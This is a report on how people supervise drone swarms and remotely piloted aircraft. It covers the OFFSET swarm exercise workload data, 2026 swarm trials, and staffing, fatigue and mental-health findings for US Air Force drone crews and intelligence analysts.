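Plays are one form of what Kolling (2017), a robotics researcher, calls switching between behaviours. He considers this method easier to learn than the alternatives, but the operator still has to pick the right behaviour at the right time and know what state the swarm is in. An operator can also change a setting, such as how far apart the drones fly, which allows finer adjustments but has indirect effects that are harder to predict.

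Operators can also influence a swarm through its surroundings, for example by placing a virtual beacon that affects nearby robots. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared beacons with selecting robots and giving them orders, and stressed that the two methods differ in where and for how long they affect the swarm. A virtual boundary works on the same principle. If an operator draws one around a village, it keeps working while they look elsewhere and applies to drones that arrive later. Boundaries are therefore a good way to protect a place, although they don't determine which targets the drones choose outside it.

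Some systems let the operator steer a few leaders that the other vehicles follow. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, this can preserve the group's structure, but it takes more than one leader and risks splitting the group. Another system, from the same American programme as the virtual reality interface, lets the operator draw on a touchscreen to show where the vehicles should concentrate, and software spreads them out to match (*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, 2022). Drawing takes the same effort however many vehicles there are.

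More operator intervention can worsen a swarm's results. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which simulated swarms searched for objects. In simple surroundings, the swarms did best without an operator. Among obstacles and narrow passages they needed help, but performance fell when operators intervened too much to let the automation work.

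### Neglect benevolence

A swarm can do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command, because its members often need time to agree on what they are doing. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. The fan-out formula, by contrast, assumes that a vehicle does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots towards hidden targets. When a person ordered a direction, each robot's reading of it was off by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own and those of the neighbours it could sense.

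Suppose three robots move in a row, and only the middle one, B, can sense both of the others. The table shows how far each robot's heading is from the ordered direction, with minus signs for errors to the left. The starting errors are invented.

| Time after the order | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | −30° | 0° | 60° | 90° |
| 2 seconds | −15° | 10° | 30° | 45° |
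| 4 seconds | −2.5° | 8° | 20° | 22.5° |
| 6 seconds | 3° | 9° | 14° | 11° |

The robots converge on a heading about 9° to the right of the one ordered. If the operator sees them spreading out after two seconds and orders a new direction, each robot makes a new error and the averaging starts again. Several quick corrections can split the group, because robots that drift too far apart no longer sense one another.

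In one condition of the experiment, Walker and colleagues delayed communication by ten seconds each way, so people saw the result of an order only after 20 seconds. In another, they kept the delay but showed people where each robot would probably be.

| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
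| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked to one another, and is zero if the swarm has split. People working with a delay gave fewer orders, and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence, but the evidence is indirect because they varied the delay, not how long people chose to wait. The better-connected swarms also found fewer targets, so staying connected evidently did not make up for people seeing everything late.

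Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence occurs in a class of simple swarms and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. In a later experiment, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to approximate the best timing. Displays helped when they showed the quantity the robots were converging on.

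A weapons supervisor has difficulty telling a swarm that is still settling from one that has gone wrong. If drones start to drift towards a village, the supervisor may want to wait a few seconds to see whether they correct themselves, but those seconds may be the only time left to stop an attack. An abort order therefore shouldn't depend on the drones agreeing with one another. Walker's robots had such an order, which made each one stop its motors. A flying munition needs a safe equivalent, such as climbing away from the target.

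### The OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell

The most detailed evidence about swarm commanders comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA. OFFSET aimed to let one person deploy up to 250 ground and air robots across about ten city blocks. Adams and colleagues studied one team's commanders during the programme's last exercise, at an army training town in Kentucky in November 2021.

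The robots were small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed codes representing things such as enemies, non-combatants, explosives and a high-value target. Some codes could "neutralise" a robot by Bluetooth, and the robot then had to find a medic. In a typical mission, the swarm gathered information, located the high-value target and secured it. The commander worked in a closed room without a view of the robots, in shifts of 1 to 3.5 hours.

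#### How the researchers estimated workload

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's mental, physical, speech and hearing load from these signals. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual load from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. They combined everything on a scale from 0 to 100:

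workload = 100 × (R + M) / 70.4

R is the load the software estimated from the sensors, M is the earlier model's average load for whatever the sensors couldn't capture, and 70.4 is that model's highest total. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

Because the visual part was a fixed average, a commander searching the display frantically scored no higher on it than one barely looking, which would hide some overload. Stress raises the heart rate and so inflated the physical part, which would exaggerate overload. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around its average. The scores are therefore better for seeing when workload rose than for deciding exactly when a person was overloaded.

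#### How often workload passed the threshold

The 12 shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 17 hours. Of these, 377 (3.1%) were at or above 60, about 31 minutes in all. Eight of the 12 shifts had some overload, and none had underload. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

The share of time in overload did not rise with the number of vehicles, as a selection of shifts shows.

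| Shift | Commander | Vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | First | Up to 93 real, and simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | Second | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | Second | Up to 125, in changing mixtures of real and simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon | Both, with only the first measured | 140 real and 50 simulated | 0% |

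The first commander's worst shift involved only 26 simulated vehicles, in a hotel conference room on a rainy day. The comparison is rough because the microphone was not in use that day and an average replaced the missing speech data. Still, plays and automatic assignment seem to have made the commander's workload largely independent of the swarm's size, as their designers intended.

#### What caused the peaks

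On 16 November, important visitors came to watch, and the team launched as many vehicles as it could at once. Vehicles soon blocked one another, and the second commander started issuing new plays to clear the blockages instead of waiting for the vehicles to clear them on their own. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards.

The highest score of the exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes into this shift, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out. The longest overload of the day, three minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation had also lost track of their drones, which left many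 of the drones waiting.

The four-minute overload happened the next day, when the mobile network kept failing and the commander was struggling to issue plays to just 30 simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, strong wind brought down some of the older drones, and for a time the commander couldn't call the others back because the interface had stopped receiving their positions. The first commander described a similar failure in another shift, when the team kept sending out vehicles even though the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

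Adams considers the workload peaks acceptable because they were short and the commanders recovered. That is reasonable for delivering parcels or mapping a wildfire, which she gives as future uses. But a missile engagement can be over in far less than four minutes, and the overloads tended to come when vehicles had failed or the display was unreliable, which is also when supervising a weapon matters most.

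#### What the exercise leaves open

Both commanders had helped build the system, had worked on it since 2017, and used the interface for several hours a week. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks' training would probably find the same work harder, but results from two people can't show how much harder.

The commanders also had a team helping them. A colleague told them which plans and plays to issue, an experimenter relayed radio messages, and others changed batteries and watched for danger. On the afternoon with 140 real vehicles, two commanders divided the town between them. A single commander supervised more than 100 vehicles only when some were simulated, and the simulated ones never blocked one another or crashed. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers its own question with "Absolutely" and mentions 250 vehicles at once, which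 goes well beyond what the measured shifts support.

The largest gap is that nobody scored how well commanders judged what the swarm had found, though the paper reports that they completed their missions. They had little to judge, because the software could read from each printed code whether it stood for an enemy or a non-combatant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more errors and might increase the commander's workload. Live video might help a commander check, but the team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use. Outdoors, the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact, and inside buildings there was no connection.

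### Trials and products in 2026

More recent demonstrations have used real weapons, but with far fewer vehicles and fewer published measurements. *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii*, published by the Polish technology site Chip.pl in February 2026, describes a Pentagon video of one soldier directing three small attack drones with live munitions against three separate targets. It calls this probably the first documented case of one person controlling a lethal attack by several drones. The soldier gave general orders, and Auterion software divided the work among the drones.

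Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said the test showed a historic level of trust in the system. This is a seller describing its customer's trust, and a video of one successful attack can't show how often such attacks fail or whether the soldier could have spotted a wrong target. Chip.pl also reported that if the drones lose contact with the operator completely, each will carry on with its task. This makes the swarm harder to jam, but the operator can no longer stop the attack, and the only control left is what the soldier decided before the connection failed.

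According to Chip.pl, drones with Auterion's software were already carrying out AI-assisted attacks in Ukraine every day, but the company's swarm software had not yet been used in combat there. That month, TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* described true swarming as largely unproven in combat. It noted that drone light shows, often cited as examples of swarming, follow routes programmed in advance from a central computer and would not withstand jamming.

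Other companies are working on commands in ordinary language. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes a demonstration by the American start-up Scout AI in which drones destroyed a target after simple spoken orders. A commander can tell the software to "find the red vehicle" instead of telling a vehicle to move forward ten metres, and the software may send other drones to look. Such orders are quick to give, but if there are two red vehicles, the order doesn't specify which one the commander meant and the software has to choose, whereas a commander using a map could point to the right one.

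The US military is testing such software in a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would let one operator direct many kinds of unmanned vehicle by voice, text or touch. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, launched the competition in January 2026 with prizes of up to $100 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test the entries live and consider whether they reduce the operator's workload, and that the department plans to publish the results when the competition ends. These results could be much more useful than company videos. But a low workload is only good if the operator still checks the targets, since the easiest way to reduce workload is to give the operator fewer decisions.

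### What the person still decides

A person commanding a drone swarm may make very different decisions from one system to another, even if the makers of each system say that person is in control.

| What the person decides | Example | What is left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | Approving every strike that the swarm proposes | Routes, and which drone attacks |
| The area and the type of target | Calling a play to attack rocket launchers inside a drawn boundary | Which objects are rocket launchers, and when to attack them |
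| The objective | Ordering the swarm to stop a convoy | Where to attack, and which vehicles |
| Only the start | Launching a plan that someone else prepared | Everything that the plan left open |

The OFFSET commanders moved between these levels. They decided a good deal when they drew an area and called a play, but when they launched a stored mission plan, they mostly just chose when to start it. The first commander said that starting a plan took little effort but caused a lot of anxiety, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences and the interface offered no real way to change the plan's structure. On a measure of workload alone, starting a plan would therefore rank among the easiest parts of the job.

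Plays reduce the work of moving vehicles, but not the number of targets someone has to judge. Suppose each of 100 drones proposes one target an hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds, as in the earlier examples. Each hour's targets would take 150 minutes to check. A commander with no other duties who spent up to 70% of the time on checks could complete at most 28 an hour. The other 72 targets would need more people or have to wait, or the swarm would attack them with no approval beyond the original play.

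Waiting is realistic for a parked launcher, but less so for a moving convoy. Governments disagree about whether a play that covers targets nobody has looked at amounts to human control. In practice, the commander has judged the area and the type of target, and can correct a wrong identification only by noticing it among 100 vehicles before the drone attacks.

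## Staffing records and health surveys of remote crews

The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell worked for up to three and a half hours at a time, on a few days in November. US Air Force drone crews work shifts all year, and by 2020 they had been flying combat missions without a break for more than a decade. Their drones aren't autonomous weapons, because the crews choose each target themselves. But their job involves watching armed machines through a screen, and auditors and military doctors have studied them since the mid-2000s.

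Remote control lets a fresh crew take over without the aircraft landing, but crew duty periods stop limiting the aircraft's endurance only if there are enough fresh crews. Pentagon planners once expected remote control to solve the problem of tired crews, and a 2005 planning document included the claim that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance" (quoted in Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008, *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue*).

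### The people behind one aircraft

A pilot flies the Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drone, and a sensor operator controls its cameras and other sensors. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit for the US Congress, explains that a crew near the airfield handles take-off and landing, while a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission. Intelligence analysts also study the video. The crews in the United States usually go home to their families after each shift, according to *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*.

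The Air Force counts its drone missions in combat lines. One line is the capacity to keep a drone over a region almost continuously. Covering a day in eight-hour shifts takes three crews. In 2006, a Nevada squadron flying the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, worked six days and then had three off. On that schedule each crew is on duty two days in three, so a line needs 4.5 crews. More are needed to cover leave, illness, training, briefings and paperwork. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, and the Air Force's requirement was 12.

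| For one aircraft in the air around the clock | Crews | Pilots and sensor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Three shifts a day, with no days off | 3 | 6 |
| Six days on, three days off | 4.5 | 9 |
| The squadron in 2006 | 6.8 | about 14 |
| The Air Force's requirement | 12 | 24 |

The table leaves out the launch crews, analysts and mechanics. Making the weapon autonomous would remove some of these jobs, but someone would still have to supervise it day and night. On the squadron's schedule, filling one supervisor's post would take at least 4.5 people, not counting cover for leave or training, and nine if two supervisors took turns at the screen, each watching for half the shift.

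### Shortages of crews and instructors

The Air Force flew 33 combat lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015. An earlier GAO report found that the Air Force required 76% more drone pilots than in 2013, but about the same number of fighter pilots. Recruitment did not keep up. In the next table, authorised posts are those that Congress had funded.

| | Authorised posts | People assigned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
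| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |

The Air Force gained more than 400 drone pilots in four years but was still a fifth short of the number it needed, because it kept adding posts. The shortfall among sensor operators had been under 10% in 2016. According to GAO, the Air Force justified a retention bonus for sensor operators by pointing out that private contractors were offering experienced ones more than $100,000 a year.

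The school that trained most of the crews was also short of instructors. In September 2019 it had 75% of its authorised pilot instructors and 58% of its sensor operator instructors. Even the authorised numbers were too low, because officials had calculated them for a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 training days. Contractors gave about half of the lessons, military instructors gave 27%, and nobody gave the remaining 20%. In June 2019 the Air Force suspended about 15% of the training to shorten the course. When squadrons lose experienced people and receive less thoroughly trained ones, their crews need more of their attention for the same screen, which affects how many aircraft each crew can supervise.

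### One crew for several aircraft

If each crew in the Nevada squadron had flown two aircraft, the squadron would have had 13.6 crews for each pair of aircraft, more than the required 12, without recruiting anyone. In 2007, Nehme and Cummings called the lack of operators a significant problem among Predator crews and suggested that having each operator control more vehicles could make up for it.

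In the 2000s the Air Force tried having one pilot fly several Predators, which it calls multi-aircraft control, but one crew per aircraft remained the norm. Air Force Special Operations Command took up the idea again in December 2023, when a pilot and a sensor operator controlled three Reapers at once, for about 30 minutes according to SOFX's *AFSOC Advances with Three MQ-9 Reapers Controlled by Single Crew*. An official photo caption from Cannon Air Force Base calls that month's flight the first attempt to operate several remote aircraft from a single point of control, which can't be right if the earlier Predator trials count. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, says in its announcement *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024) that the crew used government-owned software that lets a standard crew control several aircraft.

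The demonstration is part of a five-phase plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews first move to lighter control stations that they can use from the back of an AC-130 gunship or in a city. In the second phase, one crew flies several Reapers, and in the third, it controls drones of several types and sizes. The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024) adds that in the fourth phase a crew will control formations from mobile and remote sites. Defense One's *The Reaper UAV Is Getting Its Own Drone Swarm* (2023) reported that the command also hopes one person could run a swarm of small drones launched from a Reaper. More recent plans in Army Recognition's *US Special Forces to modify MQ-9 Reaper to launch drone swarms* would have one crew control both a Reaper and the drones it releases.

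A half-hour test with three aircraft shows that the software works, but not how the same crew would perform in the seventh hour of a night shift or what they would miss. In the simulator experiment, even student pilots who had an autopilot missed more hidden targets with two drones than with one.

A crew flying several aircraft has the most difficulty when one of them becomes busy. Suppose a crew is watching three roads with three Reapers, and soldiers near one road call for a strike. The pilot and the sensor operator both have to concentrate on that aircraft. The other two can circle while nobody watches their video, or another crew can take them over. Keeping that crew on duty and free uses up part of the saving in staff. With one reserve crew for every two crews flying three aircraft each, three crews would cover six aircraft, an average of two per crew instead of three.

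Passing aircraft to a reserve crew also means a handover in the middle of a fight. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) reports that several military drones had been lost or damaged during handovers or as an indirect result of them. It also cites a 1959 experiment in which air traffic controllers did markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over. In a later study of controllers' errors, nearly half came within 30 minutes of the start of a turn at the screen. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long turns usually lasted. If they lasted an hour, half of the errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if errors were spread evenly.

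Whether multi-aircraft control would give tired crews more rest depends on what commanders do with the crews it frees. A general who ran the Air Force's combat command told the Senate in 2016 that there was "an insatiable demand for RPA forces" (remotely piloted aircraft). If he was right, commanders would probably use the spare crews to fly more lines. Crews would then be as tired as before, with more aircraft to watch.

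### Tests before and after a shift

The best evidence linking drone crews' fatigue with their performance comes from a field study by Thompson and colleagues. In April and May 2005 they tested 28 volunteers, including 12 pilots and 13 sensor operators, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The volunteers were flying Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan on a wartime schedule that had lasted more than 1,000 days. They took the same tests just before and just after a shift, which normally lasted eight and a half hours.

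One ten-minute test measured how quickly the pilots pressed a button when a number appeared. In another, they did short sums. They also flew a 90-second manoeuvre in a Predator simulator, in which they had to descend, speed up and turn at steady rates.

| Measure | Change over the shift |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | 17.8% slower |
| Correct sums per minute | 5.1% fewer |
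| Deviation from the planned airspeed | 185% larger |
| Deviation from the planned altitude | 16% smaller |
| Deviation from the planned heading | No significant change |

Average reactions slowed most on the night shift. Slowing a simple reaction by a tenth adds only a few hundredths of a second, which makes no practical difference to someone who has 30 seconds to veto a shot. It is more worrying that the slowest reactions got longer, because this may mean that attention was lapsing, as it does in laboratory experiments on long watches. The crews described their work as at least moderately boring, and the more bored they were, the more slowly they responded.

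In the flying test, pilots kept to the planned airspeed much less well after a shift but held altitude slightly better, perhaps because they concentrated on altitude and neglected airspeed. Only one pilot reached the passing standard on this manoeuvre, so the test may have measured unfamiliarity with the simulator as well as tiredness.

Before their shifts, the crews reacted and calculated about as well as rested pilots from other studies. They reported severe long-term fatigue, but these tests did not detect its effects at the start of a working day. With 28 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also couldn't fully separate the effect of the work from the effect of the time of day, because it didn't test the same people at the same times on a day off. Wanting to go home may have affected their scores after a shift.

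None of these tests involved finding or judging a target. An earlier US Army study by Barnes and Matz, which Thompson and colleagues describe, comes closer to what a weapons supervisor does. Drone operators worked in simulated flights of three hours or eight to ten hours. At night, those on the long flights became significantly worse at detecting and recognising targets and reacted more slowly, while those on the short flights did not change. This suggests that shorter shifts would help at night, but the operators preferred longer ones because they felt they understood the situation on the ground better. Shorter shifts would also mean more handovers.

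Tvaryanas and colleagues also cite a computer model in which tired Army drone crews had almost three times as many mishaps as rested ones. Nobody had checked the model's prediction against real accidents, so it is weaker evidence than even a small test of real people.

### Surveys of fatigue and sleep

Much more of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Thompson and colleagues asked their 28 drone crew volunteers about fatigue, sleep and family life, and compared their answers with those of 44 people who flew on the Air Force's radar surveillance aircraft. The radar crews also had long missions and frequent deployments, but most of them didn't work rotating shifts. Answers from 54% of the drone group and 7% of the comparison group suggested shift work sleep disorder, in which working hours disrupt sleep enough to cause illness or distress. A questionnaire can only suggest this diagnosis,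 and the 54% represents only 15 people.

All the pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits on flying hours, and those with signs of the disorder had flown no more than the others. The limits therefore did little to protect people on rotating shifts. If an armed force applied the same limits to weapons supervisors, a supervisor could stay within them and still work a week of nights after a week of days.

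Tvaryanas and colleagues returned to the squadron's crews in December 2006 with an anonymous online questionnaire and analysed the answers of 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators. The questionnaire combined five published fatigue scales with the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, in which people rate how likely they are to doze off in eight situations, such as reading or sitting in a stopped car. An Epworth score above 10 out of 24 raises concern about job performance. The crew members' average was 10.7, and nearly half scored above 10.

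They also asked how likely people were to fall asleep in the control station during a period of high boredom.

| Chance of falling asleep in the control station | Crew members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 26% |
| Slight | 22 | 33% |
| Moderate | 15 | 23% |
| High | 12 | 18% |

Two in five of the people flying these armed aircraft who answered the survey thought they had at least a moderate chance of dozing off when bored. This doesn't mean that two in five fell asleep, because nobody had validated the question and people may be poor judges of their own sleepiness. The volunteers may also have been unusually tired and wanted somebody to know. But the survey was anonymous, so they had no obvious reason to hide fatigue, as they might when a supervisor asks whether they are fit to fly.

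Crew members who napped on duty were the most likely to have a high sleepiness score, and each step up in how often they napped, from never to often, roughly tripled the odds. Tvaryanas and colleagues read this as a sign that tired people nap, and did not suggest that napping is dangerous. Their interpretation is sensible, and commanders would be mistaken to ban naps in response.

### A new schedule that didn't help

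The 2006 survey also tested whether a new shift schedule had reduced fatigue. In 2005, pilots had changed between day, evening and night shifts every week, and sensor operators every three months. The squadron then adopted a monthly rotation with three days off after every six days of work. Tvaryanas and colleagues expected people to be less tired, because the body never fully adapts to hours that change every week. But fatigue scores were essentially the same as a year earlier. In their discussion, they write that scores on one scale, for difficulty concentrating, had become worse, but in their results section they report no difference between the two years on any scale.

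The monthly rotation may have helped the pilots and harmed the sensor operators, because it was slower than the pilots' old rotation but faster than the sensor operators'. The average could hide these opposite effects. The squadron was also still fighting two wars with too few people, and no similar squadron kept the old schedule for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that schedules are unimportant.

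To compare alternatives without waiting another year, the researchers used software that predicts how effective a person will be from their sleep and the time of day. They simulated four schedules over 180 days:

- shifts that changed every month
- shifts that changed every two days
- permanent nights for people who also slept by day on their days off
- permanent nights for people who went back to normal hours on their days off

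The monthly rotation and the first kind of permanent nights did equally well, and both did better than the other two schedules. But about 40% of the crew members said they rarely or never kept their workday sleep times on days off, so permanent nights would probably have failed for many of them. Better schedules would have needed fewer night shifts in a row and more recovery time, and the squadron had too few crews for that. Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that the root problem was too few people, not the shift pattern. Their other suggestions, such as bright light in the control station at night and places to nap before driving home, would at best reduce the harm.

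Crews reported much the same in 2019, when GAO auditors held 14 discussion groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. In 12 groups, participants said it was hard to get enough sleep, and most groups described shifts that rotated every five to eight weeks. One participant said an informal survey in the unit had found that people on long runs of night shifts slept three or four hours and then flew for 8 to 12. Specialists at one base thought people should stay on the same shift for three or four months. But some parents gave up their workday sleep schedule on days off to see their children, and longer runs of night shifts would make it harder to choose between regular sleep and time with them.

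GAO's "12 of 14" is a count of groups, so it could include groups in which only a few people complained. The auditors also warned that their findings don't represent the whole Air Force. The official records are unlikely to be more accurate. Air Force rules require crews to rest before flying and to say so if they haven't, but health officials at one base said that crew members often misreport their rest. Participants in one group agreed, explaining that someone who admits to being tired leaves the work to colleagues. A commander who relies on a weapons supervisor to report their own fatigue faces the same problem, especially when the unit has nobody to spare.

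### Distress and post-traumatic symptoms

Drone crews may watch a person for many hours, attack them, and then stay to assess the result. In 13 of GAO's 14 groups, participants said seeing or causing violence had a harmful psychological effect. In ten, they said some crew members had not understood at first that the job included killing. The psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues concluded in 2018 that crews were affected by their own actions in combat and by their connection with the people they targeted or protected, however far away those people were. GAO notes that the study may have selection bias, since crew members who felt strongly may have been more willing to take part.

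Crews also attributed much of their stress to working conditions. In a 2011 study by Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, also cited by GAO, the sources of stress crews named most often included long hours, too few staff, changing shifts, remote bases and badly designed workstations. More staff and better equipment could relieve several of these, even if the missions did not change.

Medical records are less alarming than the surveys. Otto and Webber compared Air Force drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft and found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses after adjusting for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems. Diagnoses depend less than survey answers on how someone feels that day. But pilots who fear losing permission to fly have a reason to avoid doctors, and drone crews often had trouble seeing one. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a psychologist's post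 had been empty for nine months when GAO visited. The study's comparison group was also healthy and carefully selected, and the study left out sensor operators, who make up half of every drone crew.

These findings are a good reason to look after crews, but they don't show that distressed crews misjudge more targets. Distress and inattention don't always occur together. The surveys and records measured symptoms and diagnoses. To connect these with mistakes, a researcher would have to follow the same people's decisions in a simulator or in combat.

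### Time off and medical support

In 2015 the Air Force started a programme to improve drone crews' working lives, and collected almost 2,500 responses from them and their colleagues. The programme produced more than 140 proposals, and by 2019 officials claimed "an almost 90 percent solution". GAO found that officials had often marked a proposal "complete" when the responsible office had only passed it to another office. They had marked complete a plan to rotate shifts every four to six months, but the squadrons GAO visited still rotated every five to eight weeks. They had also marked complete a plan to let chaplains and medical staff into the secure areas where crews work, but at one base these staff still lacked the necessary clearance.

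The most important reform was a rule that a unit should either fight or train, not both at once. The Air Force approved it in 2017 and aimed to have it fully in place by 2024. Tvaryanas and colleagues had said the Nevada squadron couldn't arrange this kind of relief, because it requires enough people for some to be away from combat.

In later updates to its audit, GAO reported that the Air Force had put the rule into effect by June 2024. Officials said they now had enough people because requirements had fallen and more crew members were staying. Commanders can't count on lower requirements in a larger war. The Air Force had also updated its count of the instructors it needed. GAO closed the matter based on staffing records, which don't show whether crews now sleep better or stay more alert in the control station.

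## Studies of data overload in intelligence and command centres

A drone's crew watches its video in the control station, and intelligence analysts watch it elsewhere. A commander may decide on a strike after seeing only the analysts' reports. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon would often depend on a similar chain of reporting, because much of the evidence about a target comes from other aircraft and sensors.

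### From the camera to the command post

A drone sends its video to its crew and to analysts in the US Air Force's ground network, the Distributed Common Ground System. The analysts type what they see into chat rooms, and command post staff combine these messages with other reports on a shared map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how decision-makers then choose targets and pass them to firing units, after which analysts examine the damage.

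Information can drop out at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The camera films where the crew points it | Everything outside the frame |
| Screening | Analysts watch some of the video | Footage nobody has time to watch |
| Chat | An analyst describes a moving scene in a line of text | Doubts, and details that seemed unimportant |
| Command post | Staff put a symbol on the map | The picture, and how sure the analyst was |

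If an analyst types "three men, possibly armed" and the staff mark three fighters on the map, the commander decides without seeing that the analyst was unsure. The inquiry into the 2010 Uruzgan airstrike examined reporting problems of this kind.

### More video than analysts

The Washington Times (2010) reported that the general in charge of a Pentagon surveillance task force wanted computer filters because analysts had no time to sift through the video. In the same article, another general said the commander in Afghanistan kept writing to him to ask for far more surveillance.

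In the early 2010s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's intelligence chief, Larry James, said the service's high-definition systems produced 80 years of video a day. That equals the output of about 29,000 cameras running around the clock. On the Nevada drone squadron's schedule, each post takes 4.5 people, so watching all the video live would have taken about 130,000 analysts.

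James gave a similar estimate in 2013, when he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the ground network had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need over 100,000 by about 2015. The magazine's *Let the Machine do It* reports that he attributed such an estimate to the research institute RAND and concluded, "We have to let the machine do all that."

The estimate depends on the assumption that somebody should watch everything. An Air Force speaker quoted by C4ISRNET compared his service to a football fan who watches every Sunday game in full, and wanted something like a highlights channel for video analysts. In practice, the Air Force never watched everything. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American research institute CSIS, says that some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

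CSIS reports that in 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If he meant working years of about 230 days, Maxar's customers would need almost 20,000 analysts to keep up with its imagery.

In 2021, Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues found in *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* that analysts were often too busy with routine tasks to do larger studies of future threats. More staff would not necessarily have improved the analysis.

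### Experiments on giving people more information

Even if analysts could process every feed, the decision-maker might not benefit. Marusich (2016) had 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory send four units across a map to capture targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and participants received one, five or nine reports of its position. Each report had a 50% chance of being right and was otherwise off by one square. A participant who received reports placing a target at C7 and C9 could therefore work out that it was at C8.

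People took 19.1 seconds per target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, but the differences were not statistically significant. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with five or nine than with one, so the extra reports contained useful information that did not make people faster.

In a second experiment, 28 pairs of students divided the work, with one reading the intelligence and the other moving the units. Pairs in which both students could see everything were no faster than the others, and they reported less trust in their partners and modestly lower situation awareness (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale). The awareness ratings measured how well the students thought they understood the situation.

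Pairs worked more slowly with wrong information about reliability than with none. The reports came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target when the display gave the correct percentages, 13.2 when it gave none, and 17.0 when it swapped the two. Similarly, a weapon that displays a misleading confidence score could be worse for its supervisor than one that displays no score.

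Experience may help people use extra information. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, ran 74 simulated air defence sessions with 29 senior Israeli Air Force commanders. Complete information usually improved their performance, but under time pressure it did not help the mid-level field commanders, whose position is closer to a weapons supervisor's.

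Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016), in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, studied a command staff during a two-week exercise centred on Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. They logged 19,168 emails among 213 people. Twice a day, the core staff were given an on-screen quiz, with questions such as what weapons the enemy had used in the last attack. In the first week, the scores were unrelated to email. In the second, people who emailed more colleagues tended to score lower, and people who received email from more colleagues tended to score higher.

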